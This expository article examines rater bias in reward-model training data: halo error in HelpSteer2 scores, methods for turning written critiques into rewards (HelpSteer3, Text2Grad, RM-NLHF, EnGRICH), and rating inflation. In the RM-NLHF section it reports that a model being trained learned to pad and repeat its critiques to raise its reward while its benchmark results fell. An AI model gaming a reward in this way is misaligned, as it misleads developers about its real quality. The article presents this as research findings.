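For HelpSteer2, the same person scored all five qualities of a response, which gives an overall impression plenty of opportunity to spread. Wang and colleagues report how strongly each quality correlated with helpfulness, both in this dataset and in its predecessor, HelpSteer:

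| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer (one rater per response) | HelpSteer2 (at least three) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

The figure of 0.943 is unusually high. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) examined human scores for several text-generation tasks and found that most correlations between qualities were below 0.5. The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was.

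Helpfulness and correctness scores should be highly correlated even without a halo effect, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. Raters may also have decided that a response was good and then scored it highly for both. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness mattered more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the responses were already coherent. Averaging several raters' scores also reduces noise, which can raise a correlation even if the responses and the raters' impressions stay the same.

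The correlations vary widely, unlike the even ones Thorndike complained about, so a halo that raised all five scores equally is unlikely. This doesn't rule out a halo linking just helpfulness and correctness. A high verbosity score isn't praise, so a good impression has no obvious reason to raise it. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room for any impression to show in the scores.

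In the final data, from which the team had removed many ratings that disagreed, agreement between raters on helpfulness was 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so private impressions and noise together account for roughly a fifth of the variance in one rater's score. Averaging three raters reduces that share further. Most of the 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness must therefore come from something the raters had in common. This could be a real link between the two or an impression that all the raters shared, and the correlation would be the same either way.

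### Detecting halo error

Halo error can be present even when the correlations between scores are low. Some studies found "negative" halo, where scores for different qualities were less correlated than the qualities really were. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* explains that this can happen when positive halo is combined with inaccurate ratings. Suppose two qualities, each with variance 1, have a true correlation of 0.8. The rater's overall impression adds a shared variance of 0.2 to both scores, and independent noise adds a variance of 1 to each. The observed correlation is (0.8 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.2 + 1) = 0.45, which is well below 0.8 but higher than the 0.40 that would result from noise alone.

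A better test compares correlations within one rater with correlations across raters. In the earlier example of two unrelated qualities, one rater's correctness scores correlate at 0.5 with the same rater's clarity scores, but at 0 with another rater's clarity scores if the two raters' impressions are independent. The difference reveals halo error even when the true scores are unknown. If all raters share the impression, though, both correlations are 0.5 and the test can't detect the error. The test also requires each rater's individual scores. The main HelpSteer2 files contain only combined scores, but Nvidia later published the individual scores separately.

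Some researchers look for halo by measuring how much a rater's scores vary within a single performance. *Beyond reliability* studied people who rated good, mediocre and poor performances in simulations. It used the spread of their scores to see whether they noticed good behaviour in a poor performance, and vice versa, but it acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure halo. A narrow spread suggests halo only when the performance was uneven, and researchers can most easily know that if they designed it to be uneven.

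Hosking and colleagues presented responses to one prompt as if they were responses to another. Raters should have judged these responses irrelevant but no less factual, because the truth of their claims doesn't depend on the prompt. Raters marked them as less relevant and correctly found no more repetition in them than in other responses. But they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Some raters may have counted a true answer to the wrong question as false, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. That doesn't explain why raters reported more self-contradiction, so a bad overall impression probably affected their ratings.

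Planting errors also avoids relying on people to find them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) re-checked 108 errors marked by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task, and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct.

Excluding the raters most prone to halo error probably wouldn't work, because a rater's halo on one set of responses is a poor predictor of their halo on the next. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, measured whether the same raters showed the same amount of halo each time. Stability averaged only 0.20 when the behaviour being rated changed, and 0.18 when the people being rated changed as well. It was moderate when both stayed the same.

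It is also unsafe to subtract each response's overall score from its scores for separate qualities. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* criticizes a method of this kind because it also removes true differences. If a response really is good in every way, the correction treats this as an error.

### Preventing it

One precaution is to have different people score different qualities. If one person scores correctness and another scores clarity, each person's private impression affects only one score, so it adds noise instead of creating a correlation between the two. Sometimes the developer can also hide whatever might create the impression. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a 2017 competition for systems that turn data into sentences. To minimise the correlation between ratings of naturalness and quality, the organisers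 collected them separately and didn't show the original data to the people rating naturalness. Those raters therefore couldn't mark a fluent sentence down for getting the facts wrong.

Having different people rate each quality doesn't prevent a halo effect if the text itself creates the impression. Hosking and colleagues limited each crowdworker to one type of task, so the people who marked factual errors never rated assertiveness. They still missed more errors in assertive texts, because anyone who checks a text for errors also reads its tone.

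The order of the criteria also influences halo, according to a finding by Kim reported in the review *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*. Randomizing the order stops one quality from always coming first and affecting the rest, but each rater may still be influenced by the first score they give. AI graders can be influenced much more by earlier scores. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979 when GPT-4 gave both in sequence, compared with 0.315 for people.

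Raters could also check the facts before giving an overall score. Hosking and colleagues compared people who had first checked for errors with people who had not, and found that the checkers' overall scores were more closely related to nearly every type of error. But halo error alone would make the checkers' correlations higher, because they supplied both the error marks and the overall scores, while the other group's scores were compared with someone else's error marks. A fairer test would compare both groups' overall scores with errors that a third group had found or that the researchers had planted.

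Hosking and colleagues also suggest precise instructions, many examples and trained raters. But Hoffman and colleagues say that large rater effects in job ratings have persisted through various attempts to reduce them.

### What happens when a reward adds up several scores

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the HelpSteer2 scores and combined three of its five outputs into one reward:

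reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

If a response is really 1 point more correct and nothing else changes, its reward rises by 0.8. If a good impression raises each of the three scores by 1 point, the reward rises by 0.65 + 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.9. Independent errors of about 1 point in each score would partly cancel and typically change the reward by only about 1.1.

Suppose a confident response deserves 2 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 3 for coherence, and a plainer response deserves 3 for each. Their rewards should be 4.25 and 5.70. If the confident tone adds 1 point to every score, the first response's reward rises to 6.15, above the plainer one's, even though it is worse on two qualities and no better on the third. If the tone affects only one rater in four, the average bonus is a quarter as large, and the confident response's reward is about 4.73, still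 below 5.70.

Wang and colleagues argue that scoring verbosity separately helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. This is plausible for HelpSteer2, where verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness. But a separate score for assertiveness wouldn't fix the correctness scores if raters had trusted confident responses too much. The reward model would learn to predict those inflated scores from the confident wording.

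The next step of training can make this worse. In one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues had a model write ten responses to each prompt, then paired the ones with the highest and lowest rewards for DPO. Picking the extremes favours responses whose three scores are all too high or all too low, and a shared impression pushes the scores in the same direction. The team didn't measure how much halo error its reward contained.

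Hosking and colleagues offer tentative evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. One of these was Cohere's Command 52B, which also learned from preference scores but without RLHF. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that RLHF was the cause.

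## How are written critiques turned into a reward?

If a rater gives a long answer 2 out of 4, the developer learns only that something is wrong with it. In a written critique, the rater can identify the faulty paragraph and explain the mistake. But reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so developers have to convert the critique into one. They can derive a score from the critique, have someone rewrite the response to fix the problems it describes, use it to mark good and bad passages, or reward a model for writing critiques like the human ones. These methods preserve different parts of the critique, and they handle critiques from several raters of the same response differently.

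### Reading a score out of the comment

The HelpSteer3 comments are easy to convert into a reward because each one opens with one of five set phrases, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". A short program can turn these phrases into numbers from 0 to 4. A developer can then average the numbers and train a reward model on them with the squared-error loss, as with ordinary scores. If the comments have no such phrases, a language model has to estimate the score from the wording, and that model's biases can affect the result.

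This method discards the details that make a comment more useful than a score. Two comments that open with "partially helpful" both become a 2, even if one warns of a dangerous medical error and the other complains about a dull style. The method also preserves each rater's tendency to score high or low, since a severe rater who would have given a 1 will write "slightly helpful", which becomes a 1.

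### Rewriting the response

A developer can use a written comment to train a model without computing a reward. This approach goes back to *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), in which a person comments on a model's response, a language model rewrites the response using the comment, and the original model learns to imitate the rewrite. The comment affects training only through the changes in the rewrite, so a criticism that the rewrite doesn't address has no effect.

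In HelpSteer3, people did the rewriting. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected three to five comments on each response. The raters read two responses to the same prompt one after the other and could revisit both before finalising their comments. According to the team, this made raters less likely to be too harsh about minor issues.

The team then kept the three comments whose opening phrases agreed most closely. For example, if five raters called a response "mostly", "mostly", "partially", "slightly" and "not" helpful, the team would keep the first three comments. It dropped the others because outliers in the early data, such as one "slightly helpful" against four "perfectly helpful", tended to be mistaken. The team concluded this from reading some of the comments and gives no error rate. It also left out responses that most raters called "perfectly helpful", which needed no editing, or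 "not helpful", which needed a complete rewrite.

Different raters then received the three comments together and edited the response. So HelpSteer3 combines several people's critiques, but it has no formula for doing so. If two raters call a response too long and the third asks for another example, the editor decides what to do. The comments were selected only by their overall verdicts, so three that all say "mostly helpful" may name three different faults. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage of having several raters. But if one of the two discarded raters was the only person to notice a serious error, the editor never learns of it.

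The team also discarded some comments after the editing. It used a language model to identify which comments each editor's summary of the changes addressed, and removed the rest, along with any comment that called the response perfectly helpful. This left 14,461 responses with an average of 2.3 comments per edit. The team then added a copy of each example for every possible order of the comments, so that the model trained on the edits wouldn't give more weight to whichever comment came first. The filter teaches this model to act on every comment it receives. But an editor may have ignored a comment because it was wrong or contradicted another one, and the training data leaves out those cases.

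HelpSteer3's editing data also include pairs of good and bad edits for training a model to tell them apart. These pairs are the closest the editing data come to a reward. Half of the bad edits are unchanged copies of the original response. In the other half, editors followed their own opinion of what the response needed instead of the comments. A model trained on these pairs learns to reward edits that follow the comments. An edit that departs from mistaken comments still counts as bad, even if the editor knew better.

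### Marking good and bad passages

A single reward for a whole response doesn't tell the training algorithm which words earned it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, use critiques to give each token (a word or part of a word) its own reward:

reward of a token = +1 in a passage marked as good, −1 in a passage marked as bad, 0 elsewhere

A reward model learns to write a critique of a response and then list the good and bad passages, which it must quote exactly. The policy then trains on token rewards based on these passages, which make good passages more probable and bad ones less probable. Training also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

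In one of the paper's examples, a summary describes someone with an unpublished novel. The critique is that the summary leaves out the person's worry about rejection. The labels mark "200 page unpublished novel" as good, and "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as bad. If each word is one token, four words get +1 and seven get −1. Only words in the summary can get a reward, so the penalty for the omission has to fall on words that may be accurate.

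OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the critiques and marked the passages for Text2Grad's main experiments, although the paper presents the method as a way to learn from human feedback. The team tested human feedback in one additional experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used ROUGE-L, which scores a summary from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference summary. Training on human feedback led to a score of 0.286, compared with 0.291 for GPT-4o's critiques when it reasoned step by step first and 0.275 when it did not. Human and AI critiques therefore worked about equally well here, though overlap with a reference is only a rough guide to whether people would like the summary.

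The reward model finds bad passages more reliably in code than in answers to open-ended questions. It found 71% of the tokens that the reference labels marked as bad in code, but only 22% in open-ended answers, so most of the faults in those answers were not penalized. However, people who checked a sample of its critiques and marked passages judged 82% correct for open-ended questions and 94% for code.

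Text2Grad uses one critique per response, so it doesn't need to combine any. A developer with several critiques could average the token rewards. A passage that one rater praised and another criticised would then get a reward of 0, and a rater who marked many passages would affect more of the response than one who marked a single serious error.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Human critiques can also train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the choice matches the human preference and 0 if it doesn't. The critique has no effect on this reward. A model that guesses will be right about half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique it wrote.

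Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, call their alternative RM-NLHF. They first checked how often generative reward models' correct choices came with flawed critiques. They used pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, whose raters justified each choice in one or two sentences (Wang and colleagues at Nvidia). An AI model compared these justifications with the critiques from several reward models. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% by RM-R1, a smaller model trained specifically as a reward model. The paper's summary figure is 20–30%, but two of these three rates are higher. On maths problems, where a guess is very unlikely to be right, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

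A critique counted as "flawed" if it had too little in common with the human one. Some were clearly wrong. In one example, the model called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct, although the rater had found errors in one. Others were true but trivial. A critique that gave a good reason the rater hadn't thought of would also count as flawed, so the real share of flawed critiques may be lower.

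### Rewarding similarity to a human critique

To reward good critiques, the RM-NLHF team needed an automatic way to recognise them. It took 49 examples from HelpSteer3, labelled the AI-written critique in each as correct or incorrect by hand, and tested how often different methods gave the same answer:

| Number right out of 49 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the critique directly | 36 | 24 | 13 |
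| Model compares all points with the human critique (F1) | 42 | 38 | 37 |
| Model compares only core arguments (F1) | 45 | 42 | 36 |

The team chose GPT-5 mini and a comparison of core arguments, partly because GPT-5 mini is much cheaper than Gemini. Its 42 correct answers give an accuracy of 86%, but with so few examples the true figure could plausibly be between 73% and 93%. Comparing core arguments got only four more examples right than comparing all points. GPT-4o mini got 13 right, far fewer than guessing would. If it approved nearly every critique, about three quarters of them were flawed, and rejecting every critique would have been right about 36 times.

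A core argument is a reason strong enough to justify the choice by itself. GPT-5 mini lists the core arguments in both critiques and counts a match if they make the same point about the same response. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, it ignores the human's other arguments. The similarity is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's arguments that match) with recall (the share of the human's arguments that the model found):

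F1 = 2 × matches / (model's core arguments + human's core arguments)

The model's critique passes if F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the human critique has two core arguments and the model's critique contains just one of them. F1 is 2 / (1 + 2) = 0.67, so the critique passes. If the model adds a second argument that the human didn't make, F1 falls to 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 and the critique fails. The rule can be harsh when the human's only core argument is a fatal error. A model that finds the error and adds two other core arguments gets 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5 and fails, even if both additions are true.

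The team had first tried recall alone. With GPT-5 mini, recall for core arguments was right on 42 of the 49 examples, the same as F1. But extra arguments can't lower recall, and during training the model learned to pad its critiques with too many points. Its training reward went up while its benchmark results got worse. F1 discourages this, but in longer training runs the model learned to repeat the same critique over and over. The team therefore told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a 0.

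The complete reward depends on both the choice and the critique:

| What the model produces | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong choice, whatever the critique | 0 |
| Right choice, critique fails | 1 |
| Right choice, critique passes | 1 + λ |

λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the size of the bonus. The training algorithm has the model judge each pair eight times and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the average. If all eight make the right choice, a reward for the choice alone would be the same for each of them and teach the model nothing. The bonus still separates the good critiques from the bad ones.

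Each critique is compared with a single human text. Nvidia kept three justifications for every pair, but the RM-NLHF paper doesn't explain how these became one text, and the reward can depend on how they were combined. Suppose two raters prefer response A because response B is badly organised, and a third prefers it because B is rude. If the human text contains both arguments, a critique that mentions only the rudeness has an F1 of 0.67 and earns the bonus. If it contains only the majority's argument, the same critique gets 0.

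### Predicting the reward without a human critique

Most preference data have no written critiques. Of the 164,062 pairs that RM-NLHF trained on, 36,255 had them. For the rest, the team trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the critique being assessed. MetaRM learns from the pairs with human critiques and keeps learning throughout training, because its predictions would otherwise get worse as the generative reward model's writing changed. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

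For nearly four fifths of the pairs, the bonus depends on a guess about what a HelpSteer3 rater would have written. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HelpSteer3 critiques may not transfer well to regions or cultures with different preferences.

They tested two sizes of the model on seven benchmarks, which mostly measure how often a reward model agrees with human preferences. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.634 across all seven, 1.9 percentage points more than the same model trained without the bonus. They report a larger gain of 3.2 points, from 0.616 to 0.648, but the 0.648 leaves out one benchmark. An ordinary reward model of similar size, which outputs only a score, averaged 0.687. The larger RM-NLHF model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 0.730, slightly above the 0.718 of an ordinary one with 70 billion. These ordinary reward models had different training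 data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing critiques.

The team also trained a policy with the smaller model as its reward model. Four AI judges, and no people, compared this policy's responses with those of a policy whose reward model had trained without the bonus. On average, the judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy in 52.3% of cases and the other policy in 39.4%, and called the rest ties.

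### Learning a checklist from human critiques

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that reducing a human critique to one similarity score discards much of its detail. They instead turn the critique into a rubric, a checklist of one to five points that a good critique of the same two responses should make. One point might be that response B multiplies two numbers incorrectly.

EnGRICH trains on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 have human critiques from HelpSteer3. A large AI model converts each human critique into a rubric. A smaller model then learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the responses alone, so that it can also write them for the other 48,000 pairs. Another model checks a critique against the rubric and labels each rubric point as matched, missing or incorrect. A point is incorrect if the critique contradicts it, for example by saying that B's multiplication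 is right.

With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score of the critique is:

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong, its score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had left out the point it got wrong, the score would be 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so getting a point wrong lowers the score more than omitting it. However, the formula counts only statements about points in the rubric, so a critique can add any number of other claims, true or false, without lowering its score. This could encourage the padding seen with RM-NLHF, although Li and colleagues found that EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the methods they compared it with.

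A right choice earns 1 plus half the critique's score, so the critique in the example earns 1.33. A wrong choice still earns 0. If all eight attempts at a pair are wrong, the model gets one of its failed critiques back with the rubric and the labels, but not the right answer, and tries again. If it now chooses correctly, the new attempt replaces the failed one in training.

Li and colleagues took their human critiques from the RM-NLHF team's released data, so EnGRICH also starts from one human text per pair. Every point in the rubric has the same weight, whether all the raters made it or only one did.

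The team trained two base models with EnGRICH and several other methods. The table shows their average results on seven benchmarks, out of 100:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating the human critiques and choices | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Reward for the right choice only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

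EnGRICH beat RM-NLHF by about three points on both models. In this comparison, RM-NLHF did about as well as rewarding the right choice alone, whereas its own team had found a gain of 1.9 points. Li and colleagues ran RM-NLHF themselves, with less than half as much data and different base models, and any of these changes might explain the gap. Still, the result suggests that RM-NLHF's benefit isn't very robust.

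EnGRICH's advantage seems to depend on both the human critiques and a way to adapt the lessons from them to other data. Results improved as the team used more human critiques, but the critiques alone don't explain the gain. During training, the model that writes the rubrics keeps learning from the preference labels, because it gets a higher reward when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques that led to the right choice. When the team froze this model after it had learned from the human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 66.7, slightly below the result of rewarding the right choice alone. Using the rubrics only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques gave 67.4, which was also no improvement.

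The model's critiques did get closer to the human ones. On HelpSteer3, 17.1% of Gemma's correct choices came with a critique that was flawed by RM-NLHF's definition, compared with 25.8% when the team removed the critique score from the reward. But most of what the model and the human rater wrote about the same pair still didn't match. On a stricter test, which compared every point in the two critiques instead of just the core arguments, EnGRICH's average F1 was only 0.19.

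Finally, Li and colleagues used the trained reward models to train policies. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the policy scored 84.8 before this training, 84.1 after training with RM-NLHF and 87.1 after training with EnGRICH. The policy trained with EnGRICH also scored highest on two tests of general helpfulness in which AI models compare responses.

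## Are written comments less biased than scores?

Other people can often check the reason a comment gives for a low score. If a rater writes that a response gives the wrong year for a treaty, for example, anyone can look up the year. A developer can also compare a comment's tone with its score. If a rater's scores keep rising while the comments stay lukewarm, the rater has probably become more lenient in scores than in comments. The best evidence that this happens comes from online marketplaces, where people have scored and reviewed sellers for many years.

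### Scores that rose faster than the reviews

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online labour market where employers give each freelancer up to five stars and a written review. The share of perfect scores had risen from 33% to 85%. To test whether freelancers had improved or employers had become more lenient, they trained a model on reviews from a short early period to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. Its predictions estimate the stars an early employer would have given alongside the same words.

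The average score rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average prediction rose only to 4.25. The team attributes the remaining 67.7% of the increase to inflation. Scores given alongside identical sentences also rose, which supports this explanation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Scores also rose for favourable sentences such as "good job". If employers had merely started to exaggerate their praise, "good job" would have come to describe worse work, and the score beside it should have fallen.

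For a time, the platform also privately asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. The written reviews became more positive while these private ratings were falling, so the reviews probably inflated too, though more slowly than the scores. Filippas and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of score inflation as a lower bound.

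The estimate of inflation could also be too high, because some reviews contain little information. Suppose freelancers improve enough to earn one more star, but half of all employers only ever write "thanks". The model predicts the same score for "thanks" in both years, so the average prediction rises by only half a star, and the other half star of real improvement looks like inflation.

The team thinks employers inflate scores because they don't want to harm a freelancer or deal with complaints. When the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, those ratings started to rise, even though freelancers couldn't tell who had given which rating. Someone rating AI responses has no freelancer to protect, so they may not feel this pressure.

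Scores can drift without it, though. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025) applied the same method to 5.45 million wine reviews. The average score rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the score predicted from the text stayed at about 3.77. Few of these reviewers can have known the winemaker. Scores rose by 0.20 among experts, identified by measures such as their number of followers, and by 0.15 among everyone else. Many of the reviews are uninformative ("Great with slow cooked lamb shanks"), which would hide part of any real improvement in the wine, but the informative ones should still have shown some of it.

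Both studies follow a whole population of raters over several years. Neither tests whether people who give higher scores than others also write kinder comments, and these differences between raters cause most of the distortion in a reward.

Answer choices written in words may also help, even without free text. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites a randomised trial by Garg and Johari on an online labour market, in which clients inflated their ratings less when they chose from phrases such as "the best I have ever hired". Garg and Johari's paper, *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), found no discernible inflation over 90 days. However, ratings from frequent raters gradually rose, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. A paid rater of AI responses may give that many within days.

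### What raters leave out

People often criticize in a comment by leaving something out. *Development of a nursing-specific Mini-CEX and evaluation of the core competencies* describes a trainee nurse who got a 4 and several 5s on a scale where 4 meant satisfactory and 9 excellent. The comment was that the "trainee is able to perform history taking and provide counseling to the patient". The researchers judged this consistent with the scores, and I agree if the reader knows that a supervisor who lists only what a trainee can do is unimpressed. A reader who takes the comment literally will see no criticism of the trainee.

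Readers from the same profession seem to understand such comments in similar ways. *Narrative descriptions should replace grades and numerical ratings for clinical performance*, a paper on US medical training, cites research in which clinical teachers agreed on how to rank standardised descriptions of students. But if a generous supervisor writes a generous description, every reader may agree on what it means and still overrate the student. Raters may also get little help with writing. Of the three hospital training programmes in *An Analysis of Written and Numeric Scores in End-of-Rotation Forms*, two taught staff how to assess trainees and none taught them how to write comments.

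Written reviews on online markets for illegal drugs show a hint of leniency. *Measuring the Demand Effects of Formal and Informal Communication* (2018) found that buyers with a longer history wrote more positive reviews, after controlling for the product, the week and the star rating. But this may be because sellers treat regular customers better. On the discussion forums, experienced members were less positive than others, so experience doesn't make people kinder in everything they write.

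When commenting is optional, the people who comment may differ from those who don't. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), also about illegal markets, reports that buyers mostly leave excellent ratings, sometimes terrible ones and rarely middling ones. This finding is about scores, but comments take more effort to leave, so they are probably at least as selective. Developers can avoid this problem by requiring a comment on every response, as HelpSteer3 did, though raters still choose which faults to mention.

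Because raters choose what to mention in a written comment, the halo effect can influence what they write. A rater who likes a response may describe its strengths and pass over a muddled paragraph, whereas a rater filling in a separate clarity score would at least have been asked about it. Hosking and colleagues found that raters reported more self-contradiction in responses that didn't fit the prompt, which shows that a bad impression can affect judgments about specific errors. Extending this finding to free comments is an inference, and it is difficult to test because a rater who doesn't mention accuracy may have found no errors or may not have looked for any.

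### Comments and scores from the same person

PRISM is the obvious dataset for comparing written comments with scores on AI responses, since it links both to the person who gave them. However, participants scored each response but commented only once per conversation, so no single score corresponds to a comment. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants what was good, bad or missing, and what they would change. Asking this gave even delighted participants a reason to name a fault, which makes the comments more critical for reasons unrelated to the participants' severity.

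A researcher could still use PRISM to test whether people who give high scores also write positive comments. The 1,500 participants had 8,011 conversations, or about five each, which is enough for a rough average of each person's scores and tone. A strong correlation would be ambiguous, because participants who happened to get better responses would have reason to be positive in both scores and comments. A weak correlation would suggest that comments don't simply repeat the habits in the scores, provided the researcher had measured tone well.

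Software can misread the tone of written comments. *Gender and Inconsistent Evaluations*, a study of scores and comments on trainee emergency doctors, tried standard software for detecting positive and negative language, but it counted "patient" as a positive word. The study instead sorted the comments by hand, with at least two people reading each one. Comments on AI responses have the same problem. For example, "correctly explains how the cancer kills" is praise, even though "cancer" and "kills" are negative words.

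### When one rater writes more than the others

A rater who fills in a form gives one number for each quality, however strong their opinions are. A comment has no such limit. Suppose one rater makes 8 points about a response and two others make 2 points each, all of them different. The developer can merge the 12 points into one list or give each rater a third of the weight:

| | Rater with 8 points | Each rater with 2 points |
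|---|---|---|
| Share of the merged list | 67% | 17% |
| Share if raters count equally | 33% | 33% |
| Weight of one point in the merged list | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Weight of one point if raters count equally | 4.2% | 16.7% |

When one rater makes eight points and two others make two each, merging the points into one list lets the first rater outweigh the other two together. Giving each rater equal total weight prevents this, but each of the first rater's points then counts a quarter as much as anyone else's. If one of the eight points identifies a dangerous factual error, it would have counted for more if the rater had left out the other seven.

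The choice can determine which critiques a model learns to write. Suppose the merged list is used as the human text for RM-NLHF, and all 12 points count as core arguments. A model's critique that makes exactly the first rater's 8 points has an F1 of 16 / (8 + 12) = 0.80 and gets the bonus. A critique that makes exactly the other two raters' 4 points has an F1 of 8 / (4 + 12) = 0.50 and gets no bonus, although it represents two raters instead of one.

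Longer comments can also have more influence when a model learns to imitate comments. HelpSteer3 limits comments to between 50 and 250 words. If the training loss is averaged over all the tokens in a batch, a comment at the upper limit has about five times the influence of one at the lower limit. PRISM's comments averaged 29 words with a standard deviation of 19, so a long one can easily have several times as many words as a short one. These comparisons are calculated from word counts, and how much a rater's wordiness changes a finished reward model is an open question.

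Unusual comments are harder to spot than unusual scores. A score of 1 is clearly far from two scores of 4, but two comments can have no point in common either because the raters disagree or because one wrote about the facts and the other about the style. Developers therefore can't treat a lack of overlap as evidence that one rater is wrong.

### What happens to a point that only one rater noticed

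Developers often need to shorten a set of comments. EnGRICH's rubrics, for example, have at most five points, so an AI model that turned these 12 into a rubric would have to merge or drop some. One simple rule is to keep whatever at least two raters mentioned.

Suppose a summary of written comments keeps only the points made by a majority of raters. If each of three raters independently has a 30% chance of noticing a serious error, at least one notices it 66% of the time, but two or more do so only 22% of the time. The summary therefore omits the error in two thirds of the cases where someone found it. Averaging scores preserves some of the effect of a single objection, since two 4s and a 1 have a mean of 3.

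A summary that keeps every point from the raters' comments would preserve correct reports of errors, but also every mistaken complaint. If a language model writes the summary without a rule for which points to keep, its choice may depend on how forcefully each rater wrote. The main advantage of comments is that the developer can check the reasons they give. If only one rater says that a response gives the wrong year for a treaty, looking up the year is better than counting votes. A complaint about tone is harder to settle this way, so the summary should at least record how many raters made each point.

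### The model that reads the comments

When a language model converts comments into scores, it acts as another rater, and its habits add a term to the rating equation:

score read from a comment = quality of the response + writer's offset + reader's offset + noise

If one model scores both responses from their written comments and its offset is constant, the offset cancels from the difference between the scores, just as a human rater's would. It doesn't cancel if the developer changes models between rounds of feedback or if the offset depends on the text.

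Sunkavalli, who fixed his main hypotheses before collecting the data, found large offsets of this kind when AI models grade essays. On the Portuguese exam, the graders' severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Eleven of the twelve models scored below the human reference, and the average across all twelve was about 88 points below it. The human scores are an uncertain standard because they came from websites that correct practice essays. But trained raters had scored the English essays, and all eleven models tested on those were also more severe than the raters, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale. Averaging several models would therefore leave much of the severity.

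Updates to a model can change its severity too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor did. A developer who used the older Sonnet for one round of comments and the newer one for the next might conclude that the responses had got worse. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five shifts that Sunkavalli studied.

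His results on halo are less clear. The planned analysis measured how strongly a grader's scores for separate qualities still correlated after a statistical model had accounted for the quality of the essay and the grader's severity. This correlation averaged 0.26 for the AI models and 0.15 for trained people, but the two groups had graded different essays. Sunkavalli then had the models grade the same two sets of English essays as the people:

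| Remaining correlation between qualities | AI models (median) | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The models now showed less halo than the people. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because he added this check after seeing the first result. He also tested a remedy that seems more useful, which was to ask about each quality in a separate request. This cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models, though it didn't help one of them.

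Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine AI models with human raters of hate speech. The main comparison used 70 social media posts, each with more than 200 human ratings, and ten questions that ranged from whether a post was respectful to whether it called for mass killing. A Rasch model (explained two sections below) placed people and AI models on one scale of severity, which in this study means reluctance to call a post hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, with values from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's.

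The models' severity also depended on the question. They applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were mostly less likely to label a post as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. For one post about violence against disabled people, 75% of the human raters and 11% of the models labelled it a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most serious questions more literally. In a larger set of 5,990 posts, all nine models were also more likely to label posts about Muslims as hateful than the human scale predicted. A single correction for each model would not remove these differences.

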